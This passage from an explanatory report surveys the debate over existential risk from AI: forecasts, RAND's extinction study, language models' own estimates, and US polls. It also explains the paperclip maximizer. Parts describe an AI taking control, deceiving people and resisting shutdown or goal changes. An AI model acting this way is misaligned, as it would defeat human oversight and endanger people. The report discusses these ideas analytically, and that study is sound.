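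Knowing about instrumental convergence was only weakly correlated (0.23) with rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, so differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the differences in opinion. Field also asked respondents to read a short passage, which for most of them was a warning about AI or technology in general. Their opinions hardly changed, but a few minutes of reading is a weak test. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up spent 80 hours on the subject and could restate the case for concern accurately, yet their final estimate of the risk was 0.12%. Ignorance may explain why some AI engineers are unconcerned, but it can't explain the views of the best-informed sceptics.

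The safety researchers in Field's sample, in turn, knew somewhat less than their colleagues about the more technical parts of machine learning, although the sample included only about ten safety researchers.

### Three who said no

The news site The Conversation asked five academics whether AI poses an existential risk, and three said no. Aaron Snoswell, who studies AI accountability, called current systems "stochastic parrots" that match patterns without thinking, and argued that progress along these lines is inherently limited. Simon Coghlan, an ethicist, saw little evidence that superintelligence was coming soon, and worried that talk about it distracts from biased decisions, lost jobs and climate change. Sarah Vivienne Bentley, a research scientist, argued that people write, fund and regulate AI, so any threat must come from people.

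Snoswell and Shafiabady looked at the same systems and came to opposite conclusions. Niusha Shafiabady, who answered yes, thought the leading models were rapidly becoming general-purpose, making large-scale misuse more likely and weakening human control.

Shafiabady's argument is stronger on this point. In October 2025, Snoswell described the technology as incompatible with reasoned thought, but AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad three months earlier, and they have improved a great deal since. He and Coghlan both allowed that a future breakthrough could change their assessment. Coghlan's worry about distraction doesn't depend on how capable AI is, but it is a reason to talk less about the risk and has no bearing on how large the risk is.

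Bentley's argument is different again, and it shows how little the three-to-two score means. She and Seyedali Mirjalili, a professor of AI, both think the danger lies in human choices, but only he counts that as a risk from AI. He answered yes because he fears that people will use AI to destroy civilisation, through an arms race or a world war.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

RAND, an American research organisation best known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied whether AI could physically cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, a scientist there, describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of three began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out. They then tried to disprove it by asking whether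 an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, germs or the climate, setting aside whether it would want to.

The team expected that some people would survive an AI attack with *nuclear weapons* and could rebuild. The world has a little over 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI launched all of them at the places with the most to burn, they would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland.

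The team found *pathogens* harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. But the team judged that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that would kill nearly everyone it reached. The difficulty would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves. The team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out, according to the report's conclusion, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

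*Climate change* from carbon dioxide would leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles. But other gases trap far more heat and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The researchers called this a true extinction threat and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", although they could not say what part AI would play in it.

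The team expected to rule out extinction but managed to do so for only one of three routes. Vermeer concludes that killing everyone would be immensely difficult. An AI would need to have extinction as its objective, gain control of key physical systems, persuade or deceive people for long enough, and keep running without people to maintain it. He thinks someone could plausibly build such a system, perhaps by accident. He still opposes halting AI development, because people value its benefits.

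The report also does not resolve what would happen if disasters combined. A pathogen would not need to be so deadly if nuclear strikes then hit the places where people had survived, and a small remaining population might not survive the next natural catastrophe.

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, objects that conquerors rarely kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that took control in a similar way could then cause extinction by any method, at its own pace. The reply also argues that RAND had no reason to assume a superintelligence would use only three methods that humans have already thought of.

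The first objection is a good one, because RAND tested whether AI could exterminate people who were free and fighting back, while most people who fear loss of control expect humanity to lose its freedom first. The second is harder to assess, because the reply doesn't describe a fourth method that anyone could check. RAND's claim that extinction would have to be deliberate is also open to question. One forecaster in the 2022 tournament imagined an AI that cooled the planet to make computers run faster and wiped people out as a side effect.

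### Whose forecasts have come true?

When two groups disagree about the future, it seems sensible to trust the one with the better record. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the scores. Superforecasters did badly on AI. They gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did, while specialists gave 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and specialists 24.6%.

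The specialists had underestimated AI too, though by less than the superforecasters. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from dozens of subjects, specialists had given a 25% chance to the score that AI reached, while superforecasters had given it 7.2%. On QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages, specialists had given 43.5% and superforecasters 20.1%.

Some forecasts were more accurate. In the survey of volunteers that Epoch AI reviewed, the median prediction was that AI would score 40% on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics, at the end of 2025. The actual score was 40.7%. Those volunteers were also unusually worried about extremely bad outcomes, so their accuracy might be a reason to trust worried forecasters more.

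The tournament's results don't support that conclusion. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and a person's accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. Assuming that the world changes slowly worked badly for AI but well for carbon capture. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Specialists expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million.

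More fundamentally, a good record of forecasting AI's capabilities can't settle the argument about extinction, because capability is only the first step in the case for loss of control, and the sceptics and the concerned group already agreed on that step. No forecaster has a record on whether a very capable system would turn against people or whether people could stop it, and someone could predict every AI test score correctly and still be wrong about both.

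The superforecasters' errors weaken the case for a low estimate based on slow progress, such as the expectation that AI will not overtake humans until 2450, because sceptics have so far underestimated how fast AI advances. The errors are not evidence against the view that even very powerful AI will remain controllable.

### What 241 language models answered

In November 2026 the psychologist Julian Kauk asked 241 AI models from 33 developers about existential risk from AI, using the basic wording from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. He asked each model for a probability, a range and the most likely cause. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports the median answer in its title. Nine-tenths of the models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the same share of the human researchers had ranged from 0% to 70%. The models gave loss of control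 as the most likely cause 88% of the time and almost never gave malicious use.

Agreement among 241 experts would be strong evidence if each had reached their conclusion independently. An average of many guesses is better than a single guess because separate mistakes tend to cancel, but shared mistakes remain. If the errors of any two experts had a correlation of 0.5, the average of all 241 guesses would be about as reliable as the average of two independent ones.

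Kauk has good reasons to think that the models have a lot in common. Developers train them on overlapping collections of text, which may include this very question and published answers to it. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of the explanations. Developers also shape how models talk about sensitive subjects, often in similar ways. The 10% is between the human researchers' median of 5% and their mean of 16.2%, roughly what one would expect from a summary of what people have written.

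More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, and this explanation accounts for that less well. A typical model gave about 7% at the cheap end and 13% at the expensive end. Kauk says capable models' estimates may reflect some information about their own abilities, but he doesn't claim to have shown this, and newer models gave no higher estimates than older ones.

AI systems have also become good at forecasting in general. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) describes systems that search for current information, break a question into parts and combine several models' answers. Kauk's models, by contrast, had no web access and answered a single prompt. Even the better systems' record comes from questions that were soon resolved, so the doubt about human superforecasters applies to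 them too.

### Should governments use the numbers?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that governments should ignore all of these estimates. They believe that a state must justify restricting what people may do, for instance by forbidding companies to release their models openly, and that no one can justify any particular probability of extinction from AI.

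Estimates of the risk of extinction by AI rest on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". An insurer can price a policy using records of thousands of similar drivers, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. Astronomers have no past cases of human extinction by asteroid either, but they can count small impacts and use physics to work out how often large ones should occur. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and governments will develop.

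Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even an excellent track record doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of very small risks can be trusted. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always knows the true probability of an event, and another also knows it but never says less than 1%. The second will overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better, because saying 1% about something that then doesn't happen barely worsens a forecaster's score. The same rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% about something that does happen. Forecasters who are unsure therefore have a reason to err on the high side, and their past scores wouldn't reveal that they had done so.

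They add that people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that in some circles a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment. They also doubt that politicians understand the numbers. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, once cited her p(doom) of 15% as evidence that she was optimistic about technology.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that governments can't avoid estimating risks. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus and earlier for the Forecasting Research Institute, points out that calling a risk "negligible" is also an estimate, but a vaguer one. Numbers let people see how much they disagree and what would change their minds. They can also be useful when there are few precedents. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade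 Ukraine before 2023. On 9 February 2022, Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". By 11 February the forecasters had raised their estimate to 70%, and the invasion began on 24 February.

The example shows that forecasters can do well on an unusual event. But they could watch troops gather at a border, and wars have happened before. The example is much weaker evidence that they can forecast something that has never happened and might be decades away.

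Hickman's stronger objection is that Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that nobody can estimate the existential risk from AI, also assert that restricting AI development would probably increase it. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they know which way a policy would move it. Uncertainty by itself is no more a reason to leave AI alone than to stop it.

A government may not need a precise number. A doctoral researcher quoted in cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter suggests starting with the decision and asking how high the risk would have to be to change it. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive would justify urgent research and precautions.

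Suppose that a precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of extinction by 2100 is above 0.1%. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% are both above that threshold, so the precaution is justified whichever group is right. If a more burdensome precaution is worth taking only above 1%, the decision depends on which group is right. Some of the sceptics in the 2023 follow-up reasoned similarly. One called a 1% risk high, and another thought that policy should be the same whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%. Narayanan and Kapoor don't accept even the superforecasters' estimate as a starting point, because they think it may be far too high.

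## How many people think AI could end humanity, and how much does it matter to them?

In four national polls between October 2025 and September 2026, the share of Americans who took the danger seriously ranged from 27% to 73%. The polls asked different questions, which probably explains most of that range. Americans answer more consistently about the pace of AI development, and most think it is too fast. But in June 2026, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues.

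### Four polls and a resignation

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) summarises the earliest of the four polls, which the firm YouGov ran for Yahoo News. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll by The Argument, an American magazine. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports one that the firm Public First ran for the news site Politico. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains the latest poll.

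| Poll | Date | Sample | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News/YouGov | October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | How likely humanity is to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate, including 17% "almost certain" |
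| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026 | Adults nationwide | How concerned they are that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The dates matter because opinion may have shifted after 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Days later a senior safety researcher put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten, and news organisations around the world reported it. YouGov and The Argument had finished their interviews before any of this. Public First began its interviews five days after the resignation. Quinnipiac's release opens with "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", so its interviews almost certainly came afterwards too.

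The level of fear in the table halves by June 2026 and then more than doubles after the warnings. These differences are too large to be due to chance, since the margins of error for samples this large are only about two points. But each pollster asked a different question, so the table can't show whether anyone changed their mind.

### Likely, risky or worrying

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could be in the minority in one of these polls and the majority in another. They would naturally say no if asked whether extinction is likely. But given what is at stake, they could reasonably call the risk "moderate" or "significant", or say they are "very concerned" if asked how worried they are. Nearly half of the AI researchers who answered the basic question in 2023 gave 10% or more, so many of them might have joined the majorities in the Politico and Quinnipiac polls without calling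 extinction likely.

The share of people who see a risk also depends on which answers a journalist counts. In the Politico poll, 17% called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Another 15% saw a small risk and 7% saw none, according to Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency. A journalist could therefore truthfully write that 78%, 63%, 37% or 17% of Americans see a risk. Quinnipiac's 73% likewise falls to 38% if only the "very concerned" count.

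"Concerned" is the vaguest of the three terms, because some people will report how much they worry and others how bad the outcome would be. Quinnipiac's wording, that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, is also easy to agree with.

Whether a poll asks about likelihood or concern may still matter less than the table suggests. In April 2023 YouGov asked the same people both kinds of question, and 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, while 46% were at least somewhat concerned that it would. People may have wanted their second answer to match their first, but even so, asking about concern instead of likelihood doesn't reliably add 40 points by itself.

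Two of the four pollsters asked about likelihood and still got results 26 points apart. The Yahoo News poll used the phrase "destroy humanity", which is vaguer than "extinct" and could include the collapse of civilisation. The pollsters may also have offered different answer choices. The Argument interviewed only registered voters, who tend to be older than other adults, and older Americans worry less about AI. But age can't account for most of the gap. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 30% of people aged 65 and over were concerned about AI ending humanity, so even surveying only that age group would have lowered the overall figure by just 16 points.

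None of the four results specifies a time frame, either, and that can change the answers a lot. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 18% of Americans thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within a decade, from any cause, and 51% thought so when the period was a thousand years. A person who tells a pollster that AI will probably destroy humanity might be thinking of 2035 or of 2900.

### Rating threats and choosing between them

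YouGov had first asked about AI and extinction a few days earlier, in a poll of 20,810 adults. Of these, 46% were very or somewhat concerned about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of ...". They had already been asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence, and had read another question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". After feedback from journalists and social media users, YouGov redesigned the poll in case the earlier questions had frightened people.

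In the new version, YouGov first asked 1,000 adult citizens to consider whether humanity would end at all. They then rated AI alongside eight other possible causes. They could answer that it was impossible for AI to end the human race, and 10% did. YouGov also moved the questions about pausing AI to the end of the survey. With these changes, 46% were again very or somewhat concerned.

That is good evidence that the original questions had not pushed people towards worry. The redesign also showed how AI compared with other threats:

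| Possible cause of extinction | Very or somewhat concerned, April 2023 |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% |
| World war | 66% |
| A pandemic | 53% |
| Climate change | 52% |
| AI | 46% |
| An act of God | 42% |
| Asteroid impact | 37% |
| Global inability to have children | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% |

A quarter of Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned about aliens wiping out the human race, which suggests that people may choose "somewhat concerned" even when they are only slightly worried. One in ten said they were at least somewhat concerned about all nine threats.

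Listing other threats did not change the result for AI, because people could rate each threat as highly as they liked. The share who name AI is much lower when they have to choose. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Only 16% picked "Robots / artificial intelligence", compared with 55% for nuclear war, 34% for climate change, 26% for a pandemic and 22% for an asteroid. AI ranked fifth, as it had in 2023, but its percentage was about a third of the 2023 figure.

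The 46% includes everyone who called AI even a slight concern, while the 16% leaves out people who take the risk seriously but fear at least three other things more.

Some answers also conflict with each other. In the redesigned poll, 43% of respondents were concerned about the end of the human race in general, but a few questions later 66% were concerned that nuclear weapons would cause it. Anyone worried about nuclear weapons ending the human race should also be worried about it ending at all. YouGov calls this an example of the *conjunction fallacy*, in which people judge a specific event to be more probable than a broader one that includes it. Naming a cause seems to make people think of a scenario they had not considered when answering the general question.

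A later survey suggests the same thing happens with AI. In 2026 YouGov asked about the chance that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were concerned, including 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans. When YouGov named AI in another question that year, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned. The groups do not match exactly, and opinion may have shifted between the surveys, but people should have been at least as concerned about any technology, which includes AI, as about AI alone.

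### What has changed since 2023

The only good evidence of a change in opinion comes from asking the same question again. When YouGov repeated its original question in November 2023, 43% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race, slightly fewer than in April. The share may have been lower still a year later. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36% for a nearly identical question, from a survey of 1,110 adults in late November and early December 2024.

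Concern has since grown among liberals but not conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The comparison doesn't show whether liberals became more worried gradually or suddenly.

Conservatives did not become more concerned as AI systems improved, so the improvement alone probably does not explain the change in opinion. Party loyalty is a plausible reason for the difference. President Trump has backed rapid AI development and played down the danger, and people often follow the politicians they support and distrust what their opponents promote. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) gives some support to this explanation. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats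 and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, Republicans had more confidence than Democrats. Alternatively, progress may have alarmed people of all political views, but Trump's reassurance cancelled out the effect among conservatives.

Answers to more general questions about AI show different trends. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, in the months after ChatGPT launched. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Gallup (2026) found that the share who expected AI to do more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. On a similar question about people's day-to-day lives, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) recorded a rise from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026.

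These results can be reconciled because Pew's question captures shifts from excitement to concern, but not increases in concern. Someone who was already more concerned than excited, and has since become very worried or angry, gives the same answer as before. Rutgers asked about anger directly, and the share of Americans who felt angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

Quinnipiac repeated its question about harm in a poll released on 30 September 2026 and got 53%, almost the same as in March. The warnings that month do not seem to have made Americans gloomier about AI in their daily lives. They could still have raised fears of extinction, because someone may expect AI to be helpful until it becomes dangerous.

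### Who worries most

By the autumn of 2026, Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans on every measure, but the size of the gap varied. The table below adds two polls from September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports one for The Economist, and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports one by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago.

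| Opinion | On the left | On the right |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov) | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (Politico) | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters |
| The risks of AI are very serious (Economist/YouGov) | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 76% of Democrats | 54% of Republicans |

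The gap is narrowest, at ten points, on whether there is a real risk. Six in ten Trump voters see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, although Trump dismisses the idea.

These gaps may be fairly new. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, which publishes research on psychology and decision-making, studied 16 concerns about AI and found that political views had no statistically significant effect on how worried people were overall. Demographics explained only 8% of the differences in how worried people were. Women were slightly more worried than men, but in YouGov's poll that August, 17% of women and 16% of men picked AI as a likely cause of human extinction.

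Age matters more. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among people aged 65 and over. This difference may have little to do with AI itself, because young adults worry more about extinction in general. The gap was just as wide, 62% to 29%, when YouGov asked about the end of the human race without naming a cause, and it was similar for climate change and asteroids. The exceptions were nuclear weapons and world war, which concerned old and young equally. Young Americans were also more than twice as likely to expect humanity to end within a decade.

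Whether people who use AI often are more worried about it than others depends on the question. In 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in the summer of 2026, the heaviest users were the least likely to expect AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years. Only 29% of them did, compared with 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month. People who find a tool useful at work can still fear what a much more powerful version would do. The frequent users of early 2023 were also early adopters, and may have had little in common with the much larger group who use AI often today.

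All of these percentages describe Americans, and other countries may differ. Worry is rising in Britain too, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. Two days after Coxon's resignation, YouGov asked people in Britain whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". An event can be realistic without being likely, so the British answers aren't directly comparable with the 27% or the 53% from the United States. American polls also don't measure opinion in China, although Americans who argue about slowing down often base their case on what China would do.

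### How the public compares with AI researchers

Near-certainty that AI will destroy humanity seems to be more common among the public than among published AI researchers. In the Politico poll, 17% of Americans called it almost certain. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, at most 10% of researchers gave a probability above 70%, even though their question also covered permanent disempowerment. The comparison is rough because the two surveys asked different questions.

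The public and researchers agree more on where the danger lies. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers for their single greatest worry, malicious use also came first. Many of the 73% who fear for human survival may therefore be thinking of a terrorist or a hostile government with AI, rather than a system that escapes human control. Still, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

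The public has been much more likely than researchers to want slower AI development. In 2023 researchers were almost evenly divided between wanting faster and slower progress. In September 2026, 64% of the American public thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Researchers may have moved closer to the public's view since 2023, because a majority in the survey that Sandle reported favored slowing or stopping development.

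### Slow down, but by how much?

Americans wanted AI to slow down well before September 2026. In May, 71% told YouGov and The Economist that AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The AP-NORC result of 64% came from interviews on 24–28 September, after the warnings. The two pollsters used different samples and may have offered different answers, so the lower figure does not show that people had become calmer. Together, though, the polls are evidence against the idea that a few weeks of alarming news created the demand for a slowdown.

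Fewer people want to stop AI development than to slow it down. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% thought companies should slow down, and 30% thought they should stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI is already "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted them to continue because of the benefits. Unlike the Quinnipiac poll, it had no slowdown option, so people who wanted slower progress had to choose between pausing and continuing. If the two polls reached similar people, and everyone who would choose "stop" in the Quinnipiac poll would also choose "pause" in the Politico poll, then about another 18% of Americans support a pause only when a slowdown isn't an option.

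Campaigners have reported higher support. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. Nearly three-quarters wanted slow, heavily regulated development. The institute has an interest in such results, and tying a pause to proof of safety makes it sound more reasonable.

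Wording doesn't always affect answers this much, though. In April 2023, YouGov randomly gave people one of three questions about a six-month pause. Support was 57% for the plain version, 61% for a version that mentioned the technology leaders' open letter and their fears, and 60% for one that also included the critics' reply. About 330 people answered each version, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The version with the letter had drawn 69% support in YouGov's first poll a few days earlier, a bigger difference than any between the three wordings. News coverage of the letter may have temporarily raised support in that first poll, which came straight after the letter.

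Support depends more on what people think they would have to give up. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Most Americans already want a slowdown, so they would be giving up little. Respondents to the Politico poll considered a bigger sacrifice. According to Sputnik, 43% would accept the United States falling behind other countries in AI if that made the systems safer, while 37% would accept the risk to keep the lead. A large majority would therefore support a politician who promised to make AI safer, but the public would be almost evenly divided if the politician admitted that this could mean losing to China.

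### Why so few voters make it a priority

*Salience* is how much people think about an issue and let it affect their choices, as distinct from what they say when a pollster asks about it. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Of all voters, 25% thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

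Among voters, 27% think extinction is likely and 25% think so but don't prioritise AI, so only about 2% both expect extinction and prioritise AI. That is about 7% of those who expect extinction, almost the same as the 6% of all voters who prioritise AI. Believing that AI will probably wipe out humanity seems to make a voter hardly any more likely to treat it as a major issue. About two-thirds of the voters who did prioritise AI did not think extinction likely, so they presumably had jobs or something else in mind. These shares are approximate because of rounding, but that would not change the pattern.

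Part of the explanation is that one question asks people to rate goals and the other asks them to choose between issues. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults think it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many say the same about protecting workers, and most say it about the environment and economic growth. People can call any number of goals very important but can name only two top issues, so the fall from 80% to 6% is partly a larger version of the fall from 46% to 16% when YouGov made people choose between causes of extinction.

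People who say human extinction is "likely" might still choose two other issues because they have no settled belief about it. The inconsistent answers about nuclear weapons and extinction support this explanation, as does a comparison between polls. If 17% of Americans really were almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, we would expect more than 6% to put it among their top two issues, although the 6% figure dates from before the September warnings.

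But people do not answer questions about AI at random. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in February or March 2026 and again in June or July. Their two answers about AI's future impact on the country had a correlation of 0.64, where 0 would mean the first answer didn't help predict the second and 1 would mean it predicted it perfectly. These opinions were about as stable as people's reports of how often they used AI, which had a correlation of 0.66. This shows that Americans have real opinions about AI, but they may not have real opinions about extinction, which Annenberg did not ask about and which people have probably thought about less.

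Another possibility is that people feel helpless. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. A voter who sees no difference between the parties on AI has little reason to base a vote on it. The Future of Life Institute also says Americans see the development of advanced AI as inevitable. However, people support safety standards by 86% to 9%, which would be unlikely if they thought nothing could be done. Many voters seem to feel helpless in a narrower way, believing that something would help but that no politician is offering it.

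The evidence best fits the explanation that other problems feel more immediate. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks running day and night. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical as long as voters do not see AI's effects in their own lives. He points out that voters oppose banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI so far.

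Annenberg's results on data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, support Jain's argument. In the roughly four months between the two rounds of interviews, Americans' opposition to building new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61%, while the share who expected AI to harm the country barely changed.

The missing deadline matters here too, because a voter who thinks that AI will probably end humanity in a few centuries can consistently care more about this year's rent. In the Yahoo News poll, 85% of chatbot users found chatbots at least somewhat helpful, while more than half of all adults thought AI would destroy humanity. These answers don't show insincerity either, since a user who gave up chatbots would lose a benefit and barely change the risk.

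Voters' priorities could change quickly. Jain compares AI to abortion before 2022, when the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to it. Polls had shown that this would be unpopular, but not how badly it would damage the Republicans. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results with Jain, worries that it would take a crisis for AI to matter to voters in the same way. The comparison fits unemployment better than extinction, because voters could experience unemployment and then punish politicians for it at the next election. Nobody could vote after extinction, so a smaller disaster would have to change people's minds first.

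## How do researchers explain the danger to people without technical training?

The AI systems that researchers fear most do not exist yet, so researchers explain the danger with comparisons, invented stories and laboratory experiments. Most of these make one or two steps of the argument easier to understand but give a false impression of another step.

### The paperclip maker

The best-known example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used it to show that a machine's motives need not resemble a person's. Its goal could be completely arbitrary, and it "would resist with all its might any attempt to alter this goal". In Bostrom's scenario, well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing the machine's goals, and it turns first the Earth and then more and more of space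 into paperclip factories.

The rest follows from instrumental convergence. The machine seeks computing power to plan better, and it stops anyone from switching it off or changing its goal, since either would mean fewer paperclips. People might interfere, and they use metal, energy and land that could go towards paperclips, so the machine gets rid of them.

The argument doesn't depend on paperclips. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, tells the same story about a machine that collects stamps. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, explains that paperclips make a good example because few people feel strongly about them. If the goal were curing cancer, readers might wonder whether a cure was worth the harm.

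The example also shows why a machine clever enough to conquer the world might still keep making paperclips. Some people think it would realise that paperclips are pointless, but it could know that humans see them that way and have no reason to care.

Many people have heard a different story, in which a company puts an AI in charge of a paperclip factory and forgets to tell it when to stop. In the website Fourmilab's review of Bostrom's 2014 book, the universe ends because a factory manager "didn't hire a philosopher" to think through the goal. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, describes a machine programmed to get as many paperclips as possible and attributes the disaster to "bad programming".

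The paperclip story is easy to dismiss as a forecast about factories, because nobody plans to build a superintelligence to run a paperclip business, and today's chatbots can infer that a customer who orders paperclips doesn't want to be killed in the process. The story also suggests the wrong remedy, which is to write the instructions more carefully.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and was also writing about paperclip makers in 2003, has since said that he meant something else: people try to give the AI a sensible goal, but it ends up with a different one that looks arbitrary to them. Researchers call this a failure of *inner alignment*, while giving the system the wrong goal is a failure of *outer alignment*. The agent that ignored a coin once experimenters had moved it is a small example of an inner failure, and wording its goal better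 would not have helped. LessWrong's entry now describes a machine that makes "squiggles", tiny molecular shapes that nobody would ask for.

Bostrom and a 2017 computer game added to the confusion, as journalists and reviewers did. Bostrom's original phrase about a mistake in the goal system fits either kind of failure. In Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014), he said that it didn't have to be paperclips, but he still described people giving an AI "an explicit goal". The game spread the factory version further. Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* describes how players begin by clicking a button to make one paperclip and end by converting the universe. They feel the urge to increase a meaningless number, but the story again starts in a paperclip business.

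Corrections can also overstate the danger. *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment* rightly argues that careful wording won't solve the problem, but then claims that nobody knows how to ask for ten paperclips "and get anything other than a massacre". Current AI agents can order ten paperclips without killing anyone. The claim could only be true of a much more powerful system that already had the wrong goals, and people disagree about whether such a system will exist.

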